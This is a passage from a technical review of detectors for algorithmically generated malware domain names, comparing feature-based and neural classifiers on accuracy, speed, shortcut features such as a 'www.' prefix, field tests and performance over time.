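| Classifier | Accuracy | Malicious names missed, per 10,000 | Benign names flagged, per 10,000 |
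|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI | 99.76% | 26 | 22 |
| LSTM | 99.89% | 3 | 19 |
| Convolutional network | 99.91% | 2 | 16 |
| B-ResNet | 99.92% | 2 | 15 |

The accuracies are close to 100%, which makes a large difference in misses easy to overlook. FANCI missed about 12 times as many malicious names as B-ResNet, the binary residual network, but wrongly flagged only about one and a half times as many benign ones.

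The smaller difference, in false positives, probably matters more to a defender. If an infected laptop's first 411 lookups fail, FANCI can check all 411 names, and at these rates it would miss about one. Benign names make up nearly all the traffic on a real network, so seven extra false positives per 10,000 would mean many false alarms.

The result also reflects FANCI's own weaknesses more than those of feature-based classifiers in general. In the 2021 test, EXPLAIN recognised the benign class about as well as M-ResNet did, which suggests that better features would remove much of FANCI's disadvantage. Running a binary version of EXPLAIN in the same test as B-ResNet would show whether they do.

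### Why other comparisons disagree

Scores from different data sets are not comparable, even for the same classifier. The weighted convolutional network scored 0.738 in the 2020 multiclass test and 0.781 in the 2021 one, with the same design but different data and software versions. The 4.2-point difference is more than twice the gap between EXPLAIN and M-ResNet.

The choice of families can matter even more. Casino and colleagues point out that some families always produce hexadecimal strings of a fixed length, and that checking for such strings separates them from benign names with almost 100% accuracy. Any classifier will score well on a test with many such families.

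Most early comparisons favoured neural networks. But in 2020 Casino and colleagues reported that a random forest clearly beat the best published methods, using features that included English words in the domain name and the output of a gibberish detector. Their data covered 105 malware families, and their benign names came from Alexa's ranking of popular websites. People chose many of those names to be memorable, so these two features may distinguish generated names from popular websites much better than from the harmless failed lookups on a computer network.

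More recent studies also disagree, mostly because they compare different things. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection via Algorithm Generated Domain (DGA) Classification* (Félix, 2025) compared an LSTM with a random forest on 50,000 popular domains and 50,000 generated ones. The LSTM reached 97.2% accuracy and the forest 88.4%. But the forest used only the name's entropy and length, which are a poor substitute for the 41 values FANCI uses. The paper does not describe how the names were divided between training and testing.

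The forest's figures are also inconsistent. Its precision of 82.1% and recall of 85.0% imply an accuracy of about 83% on a balanced test set, so the accuracy gap between it and the LSTM may be larger than reported. The LSTM's figures are consistent.

Jeremiah, Rafiq and colleagues (2025) found in *NIOM-DGA* that a random forest was more accurate than a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. They computed 78 features for about 16 million domain names, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The forest reached 96% accuracy and the perceptron 94%. Because both models received the same 78 features, the test compares two ways of learning from hand-made features. It cannot show whether a network that reads the raw characters would do better.

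Tuning then raised the forest's score to 98.3%. Jeremiah and colleagues published tuned scores for six methods but not for the perceptron. They also compared the 98.3% with published scores for other classifiers, most of them neural, and concluded that their model was better than nearly all of them. However, the other classifiers' scores come from different data. The comparison lists FANCI at 78%, although it scored 99.8% in the 2020 comparison.

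Some of their results on outside data sets also contain errors. One line gives a precision of 0.893, a recall of 0.880 and an F1 of 0.718, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall.

Biros and Kantor (2025), in *Enhancing DGA Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms*, used both kinds of classifier but never on the same domain names. They trained seven feature-based classifiers on names made of random characters, and a convolutional network and an LSTM on names made of words. The division reflects a common belief that names made of words need deep learning, which the study cannot test. They warn against directly comparing scores from different data sets, but then list published models that theirs outperform.

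*PHANTOM-DGA* (Asshad, 2025) tests whether hand-made features help a neural classifier. Its transformer reads the characters of a domain name along with 14 such features: four general statistics such as length and entropy, four measures of how much of the name consists of English words, and six measures of its pattern of consonants and vowels. Asshad retrained the model without the word features, then without the consonant and vowel features.

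The metric was ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious domain name higher than a random benign one. The dataset contained about 1.8 million domain names from 52 families.

| Test names | All features | Without word features | Without consonant and vowel features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Later dates than the training names | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
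| Families missing from training | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

When the test names were selected at random, the features made no real difference, presumably because the transformer could work out the same information from the characters. They helped a little on later names and hurt a little on new families. The test on later names is only partly realistic because the benign names had no dates, so Asshad assigned them artificial ones. He also kept the four general statistics in every version and did not test the features without the transformer, so the study shows what the features add to a network but not how well they would work alone.

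Some of the most careful recent work leaves out feature-based classifiers. In *RAMPAGE*, Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán tested 17 published neural networks on the same 500,000 names, half generated by 76 malware families and half taken from the Tranco ranking. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 95.5%, so knowing only that a classifier uses deep learning is a poor guide to its accuracy. Simple networks often did as well as complicated ones or better. The 2026 evaluation of DRIFT by Lee and colleagues also used only neural baselines.

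In these conflicting comparisons, the model that the researchers proposed usually wins. Casino and colleagues and Jeremiah and colleagues each proposed a random forest and found it more accurate, while Félix proposed an LSTM and found the LSTM more accurate. Researchers naturally put more work into their own design than into its rivals. Drichel and colleagues are an exception because they proposed EXPLAIN but reported that M-ResNet was more accurate, although M-ResNet was also theirs. Their willingness to report a result against their own proposal is a good reason to give their comparison more weight than the others.

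### Names that are meant to look human

There is much less evidence about malicious domains that attackers design to fool people. *Gravity Falls* (2026) tested four detectors on domains from text-message phishing campaigns. Two were traditional methods, an entropy measure and a set of string rules called Exp0se. The other two were an LSTM and DGAD, a ready-made machine-learning detector.

DGAD reached 91% accuracy on domains made of random strings but stayed below 5% on each of the other three groups. One of those groups joined dictionary words together, and the other two combined recognisable themes with extra text. The entropy measure did not exceed 7% on any group. Exp0se did best on the random strings and was weak on the dictionary words.

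Accuracies this low are possible only if nearly all the test names were malicious, so the figures are effectively detection rates and don't measure false positives. Fixed rules are also a weaker baseline than a trained forest. The results do suggest that, for such names, having similar examples in the training data matters much more than the choice between feature-based and neural classifiers.

### Speed

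EXPLAIN's most accurate version is the slowest of the competitive classifiers. Drichel and colleagues measured the time each classifier took per domain name, including computing the features or converting the characters into numbers.

| Classifier | Hardware | Microseconds per name | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, weighted | Graphics card | 55 | 10 minutes |
| EXPLAIN, 28 features, single forest | Processors | 128 | 5 minutes |
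| M-ResNet, weighted | Graphics card | 134 | 17 minutes |
| LSTM, weighted | Graphics card | 149 | 31 minutes |
| EXPLAIN, 28 features, one forest per family | Processors | 231 | 42 minutes |
| EXPLAIN, 64 features, one forest per family | Processors | 358 | 51 minutes |
| EXPLAIN, 76 features, one forest per family | Processors | 534 | 117 minutes |

The university's network averaged 174 failed lookups a second and peaked at 2,325. To keep up with the peak, a classifier can spend at most 430 microseconds on each name. Every classifier in the table meets this limit except the 76-feature EXPLAIN, which takes 534 microseconds and so handles 1,872 names a second. Traffic exceeded that rate for only four consecutive seconds in the month. A few verdicts would have arrived some seconds late, which hardly matters when a person has to read the alert.

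The load could also be much lower if the system stored its verdicts. An average of 174 failed lookups a second is about 450 million a month, but the recording contained only about 26 million different names, so the system would have to classify only about one lookup in 17. Names may repeat less often at peak times, though.

The speed comparison between the two kinds of classifier is unreliable because they ran on different hardware. The networks used one Nvidia V100, a graphics card made for data centres, and the forests used 48 processor cores. Drichel and colleagues treat the times as comparable only within each kind. Even on the same model of graphics card, the weighted M-ResNet took 72 microseconds per name in the 2020 study and 134 in 2021. The later figure includes converting characters into numbers, which may explain part of the increase.

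EXPLAIN could probably be made faster without removing features. The 76-feature version takes 176 microseconds longer than the 64-feature version, and Drichel and colleagues attribute this to the 12 additional features. But in their earlier measurements, computing 76 features took only 37 microseconds longer than computing 64 (276 versus 239). Most of the extra time must come from something else, probably the forests, which they tuned separately for each feature set. Shrinking the forests might therefore save more time than removing features.

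### What remains of the gap after repairs

Drichel and Meyer ran M-ResNet and EXPLAIN again in 2023, with 107 classes and four-fold cross-validation. M-ResNet scored 0.787 and EXPLAIN 0.767. Both scores were nearly two points lower than in 2021, perhaps because there were more families to tell apart, including two with only five known domain names each. The gap between the classifiers was 1.8 points in 2021 and 1.9 in 2023, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the 2021 data.

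To find the causes, they examined the network's explanations for the names that M-ResNet classified correctly and EXPLAIN did not.

The clearest case was Redyms, whose detection depended on the hyphen count, a feature that feature selection had discarded. Restoring it raised the family's F1 by 53 points and brought its detection rate close to M-ResNet's. Drichel and Meyer suspect that the same problem affects other rare families. Feature selection keeps or removes a feature for every family at once, while a network can keep a learned feature and give it a small weight.

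Part of the gap came from the data error that listed one algorithm as both Ud4 and Dmsniff. M-ResNet's F1 was 16 points higher on one of these two classes, but only because it guessed better. With 107 classes, that adds about 0.15 points to the gap in average F1.

M-ResNet may also use traces of a family's number generator that people cannot easily recognise. Drichel and Meyer added randomness tests to EXPLAIN to capture such traces, but the tests helped only slightly.

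Most of the other families that EXPLAIN confuses generate similar domain names, which EXPLAIN and M-ResNet divide differently. Each classifier scored more than ten points higher than the other on four families. When two families generate nearly the same names, a classifier can score well on one by assigning most of the doubtful names to it, but this lowers its score on the other. Which family benefits may depend on details of the training.

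With the hyphen count and the randomness tests, EXPLAIN reached 0.775, which closed 0.8 points of the 1.9-point gap and left 1.2 after rounding. The mistake with Ud4 explains a little of what remains, but nobody has traced the other point or so to a specific feature.

M-ResNet's size does not explain this last point. Drichel and Meyer gave the network the top-level domain as a single category instead of as characters, then removed four of its eleven residual blocks. This cut its weights by 35.5%, and F1 stayed at 0.787. Both repairs made the classifiers easier to run or correct without reducing their accuracy, and neither would have been obvious from the scores alone.

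### How much one or two points matter

A classifier with an F1 of 0.786 can still be useful as a security tool because, as Drichel and colleagues point out, an infected machine typically looks up several generated names a day. A defender can wait until the classifier assigns several of them to the same family.

In 2021, the average recall of EXPLAIN and M-ResNet was roughly 78% and 81%. Suppose two classifiers assign a family's names correctly at those rates, with errors that are independent from name to name. If an analyst classifies 11 of the names and accepts the family that gets more than half of the verdicts, the analyst will identify the right family 98.1% of the time with the first classifier and 99.1% with the second. With 31 names, both rates exceed 99.9%.

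In practice, errors concentrate in particular malware families, so they are not independent. If a classifier has no feature that can identify Redyms, it will probably make the same mistake on the next thousand domain names an infected laptop looks up, and a majority vote will then be wrong too. The accuracy gap therefore disappears after a few lookups for most families, but remains for a handful of rare ones however many names the machine looks up.

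If the classifier assigns one DGA family's domain names to another family, the defender still finds the infected machine but may look for the wrong malware on it. Drichel and Meyer consider this less serious than labelling the names benign, which could leave the infection undetected. A security team that chooses EXPLAIN should therefore check the scores for individual families, especially how many of each family's names the classifier labels benign.

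For the binary task, the difference nearly disappears if an alert is raised only when the number of flagged names from one machine reaches a set threshold, as the 2020 study recommends. If the threshold is five, and errors are independent at the rates measured in that study, FANCI would raise the alert at the infected laptop's fifth failed lookup 98.7% of the time, and B-ResNet 99.9% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the alert would come one lookup later, still about 400 lookups before the laptop reaches its controller.

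## Do the scores hold in a real network?

The error rates behind these calculations come from laboratory tests in which half the names were malicious and the benign half came from the same network as the training data. A classifier in an office has neither advantage. Drichel and Meyer checked most thoroughly what happens without them, and found that part of the 99.9% accuracy depended on patterns not necessarily linked to malware.

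### Five shortcuts

Drichel and Meyer first repeated the usual laboratory test with B-ResNet, the binary residual network. They used up to 10,000 names from each of 106 DGAs and the same total number of benign names from the university's failed lookups in October and November 2017. The network detected 99.98% of the malicious names and wrongly flagged 0.26% of the benign ones. The researchers then used attributions to see which characters the networks' classifications depended on, and ran experiments to test their suspicions.

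They found five shortcuts, patterns that separate the classes in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. They checked that an attacker could use the same weaknesses against the LSTM and the convolutional network.

One is the number of dots. Benign names averaged 7.12 dots and had as many as 35, presumably because many failed lookups are for devices deep inside an organisation's own network. Malicious names averaged 1.08 and never had more than two.

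The longest malicious training name had 59 characters, while many benign names were longer. To test whether this mattered, Drichel and Meyer altered the generator of the Qadars family to produce names of every possible length, and gave about 147,000 of them to M-ResNet, the multiclass network. The letters came from the same generator at every length, but the share of benign verdicts jumped at 69, 133 and 197 characters, sometimes to more than half. These are the lengths at which a name needs another dot. A label can have at most 63 characters, so a .com name of 69 needs a one-character label, a dot, a full label of 63 and the four characters of ".com".

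In the clearest test, Drichel and Meyer put "www." in front of the 585,907 malicious names that the binary networks had detected. The networks then labelled 434,916 of them (74%) benign. Anyone who registers a name can add this prefix for free.

That effect is much bigger than the training data justify. The prefix appeared in 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones, odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of benign. If the networks had weighed it as one independent piece of evidence, any name scoring above 0.95 as malicious without the prefix would still have scored above 0.5 with it. Most of the detected names probably scored well above 0.95. The prefix also adds a dot and four characters, so it may have triggered three shortcuts at once.

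The fourth shortcut is the suffix. Names from the Mirai family end in online, support or tech. Drichel and Meyer trained the binary networks without any Mirai names, which also removed every training name ending in support or tech. The networks flagged all the online and tech names as malicious and classified all the support names as benign. They seem to have treated an unfamiliar suffix as a sign that a name was benign, and to have caught the tech names by luck. The attributions showed that the final "ch" in tech strongly influenced the result. "Ch" is also the Swiss suffix, which appeared in 2,063 malicious training names and only 51 benign ones.

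The last shortcut is that every malicious name was valid, while about 7.6% of the benign names could never have worked, for example because they had no real suffix. Many other benign names ended in the university's own registered name, so the networks could learn to recognise the university instead of harmless names in general.

### What the score costs without them

An attacker who registers a domain name controls its subdomains and can choose among hundreds of suffixes. Drichel and Meyer therefore proposed classifying only the registered label without its suffix, which they call the e2LD. They also discarded invalid names and kept one name for each registered label, so that a network could not score well by repeatedly recognising the university. They trained new networks for each row of this table.

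| What the network reads | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names as recorded | 99.98% | 0.26% | 99.86% |
| Valid full names, one per registered label | 98.07% | 4.24% | 96.92% |
| The same without the suffix | 97.95% | 7.13% | 95.42% |
| Registered label and suffix only | 93.70% | 7.56% | 93.08% |
| Registered label alone | 88.82% | 10.54% | 89.14% |

Drichel and Meyer's text gives the last detection rate as 89.1%, but that figure is the accuracy.

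The first step multiplies the false positive rate by 17, and the invalid names directly account for little of the increase. Even if the original networks had classified every invalid name correctly, leaving those names out of the count would raise the rate only from 0.26% to 0.28%. Most of the increase probably comes from allowing each registered label to appear only once. In the original test, the training data could include dozens of names under one registered label, and the test data could include more names under the same label.

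Removing everything before the registered label reduced detections more than removing the suffix did, although only two families, Beebone and Madmax, use labels in that position. The absence of extra labels had helped the networks identify malicious names. A malicious name with one dot stands out among benign names with seven, but it no longer does when every benign name also has one dot.

Some of the lost accuracy came from real evidence, because malware families do differ in their suffixes. A multiclass network that reads only the label loses much of its ability to tell them apart. With full names, its F1 barely changed when Drichel and Meyer removed the invalid and repeated names (0.787 before, 0.779 after). In the binary task, networks that read only the label missed every name from Redyms and Ud3, which the average score does not show.

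### A company network, 17 months later

A classifier that flags 10.5% of harmless names would be useless on its own. But that figure comes from a test that counts each registered label once, while in a real network the same few labels appear repeatedly. Drichel and Meyer therefore ran a field test.

They trained B-ResNet on registered labels from the university's 2017 recording and on names from the 85 DGAs then in DGArchive. They tested it on about 311 million benign failed lookups that Siemens recorded in April 2019 on its servers in Asia, Europe and the United States, and on the roughly 1.2 million names that 46 DGAs generated in the same month. They left out invalid names. This design corrects two faults of the laboratory tests. It keeps information from the future out of the training data, and malicious names make up at most 0.36% of the test instead of half.

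The classifier detected 85.7% of the malicious names with a false positive rate of 0.506%, about a twentieth of the laboratory rate. Repeated names probably lowered the rate. Drichel and colleagues had counted only about 27 million different names in the company's April 2019 recording, so the 311 million probably include every repeat. If so, a common harmless name that the classifier labels correctly can count thousands of times.

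The 85.7% is the mean of 46 detection rates, one for each DGA family. Drichel and Meyer tested each family separately against all the benign names, and a family with a handful of names counts as much in the mean as one with hundreds of thousands. Nymaim2 alone, with a rate of 14.8%, lowered the mean by about 1.6 points.

### How many of the alarms are real?

At a false positive rate of 0.506%, a classifier checking 311 million names raises about 1.6 million false alarms. If it also catches 85.7% of the 1.2 million malicious names, it raises about 1 million true ones. Precision is then about 40%, so about three out of five alarms are false. The detection rate is averaged over families, so the number of true alarms could be somewhat higher or lower, but precision would be only 43% even if the classifier caught every malicious name.

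Drichel and Meyer also reported approximate detection rates for other thresholds. The next table shows the same calculation for those rates. The last column assumes that only 1% of the malicious names appear in the traffic.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision | Precision with 1% of the malicious names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | 311,000 | 804,000 | 72% | 2.5% |
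| 0.2% | 78% | 622,000 | 936,000 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.506% | 85.7% | 1,574,000 | 1,029,000 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.8% | 89% | 2,488,000 | 1,068,000 | 30% | 0.4% |

The last column, with 1% of the names, is closer to real life. The full 1.2 million names are everything that 46 DGAs produced in a month, and no ordinary company has machines infected with all 46 families. With 1% of the names, more than 97% of the alarms are false even at the strictest threshold.

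*A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez) covers 32 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and finds that most proposed defences don't address practical requirements such as a false positive rate below 0.1%. The table suggests that even 0.1% is too high if every flagged name becomes an alert. That rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day in a network of this size, although an analyst could dismiss many of them together as repeats.

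### Deciding about machines instead of names

Drichel and Meyer point out that nobody intended name-only classifiers to trigger decisions on single names. Waiting for several flags from one machine loses few detections and removes most false alarms, because a healthy machine only occasionally looks up a name that resembles a generated one.

In a network of 10,000 healthy machines that each make 100 failed lookups a day, the classifier would flag about 5,000 names a day at the field test's false positive rate. If its errors are independent, only about two of those machines a day would have five or more names flagged. An infected laptop whose first 411 lookups fail would have about 350 flagged.

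However, real errors come in clusters. A program that looks up strange names for a harmless reason does it repeatedly, and the machine it runs on can exceed any threshold. FANCI's false alarms were strongly clustered. Schüppen and colleagues filtered them with two lists of trusted names, one of popular websites and one of names that were common on the local network. At the university, the 100 most popular websites removed five of 6,522 false alarms. Adding the local list left 1,596, so about three quarters of the false alarms were for names under a few domains common on the local network. With a million popular websites and the local list, 660 remained at the university, and 2,544 of 11,431 at Siemens.

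Families that join dictionary words can also be detected over several lookups, because they repeat words across names. *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* (2019) describes a filter that needs between 3 and 27 failed lookups to detect them with high confidence. It is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. By the same reasoning, a generator that picks at random from 1,000 words has an even chance of repeating one after 38 picks, or 19 two-word names.

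Counting flags does not help with a family that the label-only classifier misses completely, such as Redyms. Drichel and Meyer therefore proposed running two classifiers side by side, one on the registered label and one on the full name.

| Label-only verdict | Full-name verdict | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | The name is benign |
| Malicious | Benign | An attacker may be using a shortcut to hide |
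| Benign | Malicious | The evidence may lie outside the label |
| Malicious | Malicious | An algorithm very probably generated the name |

When the two classifiers disagree, an analyst can see which part of the name to look at. But Drichel and Meyer report no false positive rate for the pair. If a flag from either classifier raises an alarm, the pair's rate is at least as high as that of the worse classifier. A Redyms name with "www." in front might also get past both, since the label-only classifier misses the family and the prefix can make the other misclassify it.

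### Both kinds of classifier outside the laboratory

The field test included only a neural classifier. Two other sets of results show how feature-based ones fare when the network changes.

Schüppen and colleagues trained FANCI on data from the university and tested it on Siemens data, then did the reverse. Drichel and colleagues later ran the same tests with B-ResNet. Both studies measured false positive rates.

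| Trained on | Tested on | FANCI | B-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | University | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| University | Company | 0.87% | 0.47% |
| Company | University | 0.38% | 0.24% |

Both classifiers produced more than three times as many false positives when they moved from the university's network to the company's. Neither kind clearly adapted better, and B-ResNet still performed better than FANCI. The increase is partly because the company's domain names are harder to classify. Even after training on company data, FANCI had a false-positive rate of 0.42% there.

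In the two cross-network tests, both classifiers detected more than 99.9% of the malicious names, but these rates are less reliable. For families with few known names, Schüppen and colleagues put every name into every data set, so FANCI's training and test data shared some malicious names. Both classifiers were also given full names, which still contained all the shortcuts.

The other results come from live traffic. Sivaguru, Choudhary and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of DGA Classifiers*, trained an LSTM and a random forest on domain names from malware families and from Alexa's ranking of popular websites. In a laboratory test at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the LSTM detected 95.2% of the malicious names and the random forest 88.4%. But 787,718 of the 792,278 benign test names had also been in the training data, so the test gave little evidence of how the classifiers would handle unfamiliar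 benign names.

Sivaguru and colleagues then ran both classifiers on one day of traffic from August 2018. It contained about 57.7 million distinct names that resolved, of which 7,416 were on blocklists of known generated names. They also retrained both classifiers with a million names from real traffic instead of the popular websites. A few of those names were probably malicious, but resolved malicious names are so rare that mislabeling them matters little.

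| Classifier | Benign training names | Names flagged | Known malicious names found | Flags per known name found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Popular websites | 839,212 | 6,068 | 138 |
| Random forest | Popular websites | 207,661 | 3,645 | 57 |
| LSTM | Real traffic | 146,067 | 5,623 | 26 |
| Random forest | Real traffic | 108,599 | 2,873 | 38 |

When Sivaguru and colleagues inspected the flagged names by hand, they found many legitimate ones, up to a few hundred thousand, including names from content delivery networks and the blogging service Blogspot. Some of the other flagged names may belong to malware that nobody had listed.

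Which classifier looks better depends on the benign names used for training. When these came from popular websites, the LSTM found more malware than the forest but raised four times as many flags, too many for any security team to handle. When they came from real traffic, the LSTM found almost twice as many known malicious names as the forest, with about a third more flags. A neural network may fit the quirks of a website ranking more closely than a forest does, and so lose more performance on names from other sources. The forest's features were selected less carefully than EXPLAIN's, so these results do not show how well the best feature-based classifier would do.

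### What the benchmarks take for granted

Few studies run checks like these. The survey by Cebere and colleagues found most detectors fragile. It covers nine assumptions, some foundational and others about experiments or deployment. For each, it explains the underlying security concept and recommends better practice.

Ranking a network above a forest from a benchmark means assuming that the benign names resemble those the classifier will meet, and that the extra points come from recognising generated text. But when Sivaguru and colleagues changed only the benign names, the number of flags from the LSTM fell by more than 80%, and Drichel and Meyer traced some of the extra points to dots and prefixes. A balanced test set also does not reflect the base rate in deployment. These results do not show that the forest is the better classifier, but a lead of 0.15 points of accuracy is far smaller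 than the changes that a new set of benign names can cause.

### Do feature-based classifiers take the same shortcuts?

Feature-based classifiers can use these shortcuts too, as their feature lists show. FANCI's 21 features include the length of the full name, the number of labels, whether the name starts with "www." and whether its suffix is valid. These match four of the five shortcuts. FANCI has no feature for which valid suffix a name uses, but EXPLAIN and the forest of Sivaguru and colleagues do. The forest also has a flag for ten suffixes with a bad reputation.

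Putting "www." in front of the Kraken name cdzogoexis.tv shows how the prefix would reach FANCI's forest.

| FANCI feature | cdzogoexis.tv | www.cdzogoexis.tv | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 | 17 | More benign |
| Labels before the suffix | 1 | 2 | More benign |
| Starts with "www." | 0 | 1 | More benign |
| Vowel ratio | 0.40 | 0.31 | More malicious |
| Share of characters in consonant runs | 0.30 | 0.46 | More malicious |

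The prefix makes the name's structure look more harmless and its letters look more random. Only running the forest would show which effect wins.

Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy FANCI or EXPLAIN would lose on the registered label alone. Drichel and Meyer cite FANCI, which was published at a leading security conference, as an example of a detector with biases of this kind, but they ran their removal tests only on neural networks.

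FANCI would probably lose at least as much as B-ResNet. On a bare label, its number of labels, "www." check and suffix check have the same value for every name, and its mean label length equals the total length. EXPLAIN has more features that describe the letters, so it might do better in the binary task, but it would lose the suffix features that help it identify the malware family.

The test would be easy to run, since the code for both classifiers is public. A developer can identify the suspect features without attributions, delete them and retrain the forest. Some of the deleted information would remain in other features. For instance, the entropy of letter pairs reveals a name's length whenever no pair repeats, so a forest without a length feature could still learn that long names tend to be harmless.

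## Which holds up better against new malware and deliberate evasion?

Nobody seems to have compared the best feature-based classifier with the best neural one on malware that appeared after both were trained. The closest evidence, the 2020 comparison of FANCI with three neural networks, suggests that the networks' lead shrinks a great deal when the malware is new.

### Families missing from the training data

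In 2020, Drichel and colleagues repeated their binary comparison once for each DGA family, leaving that family out of the training data and then testing the classifiers on its domain names.

| Classifier | Malicious names missed per 10,000, known families | Malicious names missed per 10,000, left-out families | Benign names flagged per 10,000, left-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI | 26 | 361 | 25 |
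| LSTM | 3 | 269 | 17 |
| Convolutional network | 2 | 304 | 15 |
| B-ResNet | 2 | 283 | 13 |

FANCI missed about 12 times as many domain names as B-ResNet when the malware families were in the training data, but only 1.3 times as many when they were left out. Most of the networks' advantage therefore came from recognising families they had been trained on.

Both kinds of classifier did well in absolute terms, but the test was easy. A left-out family may still have a close relative in the training data, and all the classifiers read full domain names, so they could use shortcuts in the dots and suffixes. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) tested a residual network that reads only the registered label, without the suffix. It detected an average of 75.8% of the names from 27 families that entered DGArchive after the network's training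 data ended.

Time matters much less for families in the classifier's training data. In the 2020 study, a B-ResNet missed 0.23% of malicious names 17 months after its training data ended, about ten times the usual rate. Four new families caused nearly all of the increase. Without them, the network detected 99.98% of malicious names, presumably because a family's algorithm keeps producing the same kind of name.

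### Six years without retraining

In the longest test, Lee and colleagues trained their transformer DRIFT and ten other neural classifiers on domain names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on each of the next six years without updating them. Of the 148 malware families, 83 appeared only in the test data. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent. The F1 covers all six years together.

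| Classifier | F1 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.965 | 3.3 / 4.0 | 3.1 / 4.5 | 3.4 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 4.7 | 8.8 / 6.6 | 9.7 / 6.7 |
| M-ResNet with B-cos | 0.962 | 4.0 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.8 / 5.2 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 10.9 / 6.9 |
| LSTM (2016) | 0.958 | 3.8 / 5.0 | 3.6 / 6.0 | 3.9 / 6.5 | 4.7 / 6.8 | 10.9 / 7.4 | 12.0 / 7.5 |
| B-ResNet | 0.955 | 4.3 / 5.7 | 4.2 / 6.2 | 4.5 / 6.4 | 5.3 / 6.6 | 9.7 / 8.4 | 10.8 / 8.5 |
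| Convolutional network | 0.948 | 2.5 / 6.8 | 2.3 / 7.9 | 2.5 / 8.3 | 3.0 / 8.6 | 6.7 / 10.0 | 7.4 / 10.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.849 | 19.9 / 19.1 | 20.1 / 19.2 | 19.7 / 18.9 | 20.0 / 19.2 | 20.0 / 19.3 | 20.0 / 19.3 |

The residual network with B-cos layers, which make it easier to inspect why a network reached a decision, came second. It scored only 0.3 points less than DRIFT, so the easier inspection came with little loss in performance. The result does not show that the B-cos layers improved the score, because the plain residual network in the test, B-ResNet, was much shallower. The LSTM, the oldest design in the table, came third, ahead of several networks published between 2023 and 2025.

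The F1 scores show little of the decline. About two thirds of the test names were malicious, and only about 7% of the benign ones came from 2024 and 2025, so the worst years for false positives barely affect the scores. The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With the two error rates for 2025 weighted equally, the average is 8.2% for DRIFT, 8.8% for the convolutional network and 8.9% for the B-cos network. The convolutional network raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware, and part of that difference may come from the models' different cut-offs.

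For every classifier except Llama, the false positive rate roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in how people name legitimate sites, such as new services and creative brand names. But the rates had barely moved from 2020 to 2022, so naming changes alone don't explain a sudden doubling. The number of benign names they collected fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024. Alexa's ranking closed in 2022, and the mix of names collected may also have changed.

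The rise in missed malware is easier to explain, because 67 of the 148 families first appear in the data in 2024. DRIFT missed 14.4% of domain names from the 83 families absent from training, the lowest rate among the four classifiers that Lee and colleagues compared on those families.

These results don't settle whether feature-based or neural classifiers hold up better, because none of the ten baselines uses hand-engineered features. FANCI's features would have helped with only some of the harmless names that DRIFT wrongly flagged. Half the letters in hexieshaanxi are vowels and it has no run of more than two consonants, which are both signs of a harmless name. But jgpnis has one vowel and a run of four consonants, so FANCI would probably flag it too.

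The false positive rates are also weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on an office network. The benign names came from lists of popular websites rather than failed lookups, and each name counted once. In the Siemens field test, where common names probably counted many times, a label-only neural network flagged about 0.5%.

### Language models

The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored by far the worst, flagging about one in five benign names and missing about one in five malicious ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that general training on text is not enough to make a model a robust detector of generated names. They also write that every model's false positive rate had risen by 2025, but Llama's stayed at 20% throughout. Its miss rate barely changed when 67 new families appeared. Such steady errors look more like a fault in the set-up, perhaps in how the program turned the model's text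 into a verdict, than a failure to keep up with new names.

Other results for the same model are better. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B, on data covering 59 malware families. They then ran 12 experiments, each leaving a different family out of training and using only 6,000 training names. They report that their approach beat earlier methods, particularly on unknown families. Their benign names came from Alexa, so the test has the same weakness as most others.

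Lee and colleagues' result therefore applies to one small model from 2024 and one way of fine-tuning it. The much stronger models released in 2026 do not seem to have been tested on this task yet.

### How often to retrain

The 2020 study recommends retraining when new DGAs appear, and as often as possible to keep false positives low. Its results make frequent retraining look less urgent for that second purpose, since B-ResNet's false positive rate was 0.21% one month after its training data ended and 0.22% after 17 months. Both rates were higher than the 0.15% in the standard test, but the ageing tests used company data, which is harder to classify than the university data in the standard test.

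Lee and colleagues compared two ways of retraining DRIFT and three of the baselines each year. One trains a new model from scratch on all the data so far, and the other updates last year's model with one training pass over the newest year's names. Updating generally gave better results. For DRIFT, the update changed only the small classifier at the end and left the two transformer branches frozen, yet DRIFT still had the highest F1 in every test year. This saves a lot of computing time, since the original training took about 75 hours on one graphics card.

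The gains from retraining do not last, however. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got worse within a year or two. The main work of retraining is also hard to avoid, because someone has to notice that domain names have changed and get correct labels for the new ones.

A feature-based forest can be faster to retrain, since EXPLAIN's simplest version trained in five minutes. But retraining only changes how the forest uses its existing features. If a new family differs in a way that no feature measures, as Redyms did with its hyphens, a person has to notice the difference and write a new feature. A network can learn the difference from enough labelled examples.

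### Scam names sent by text message

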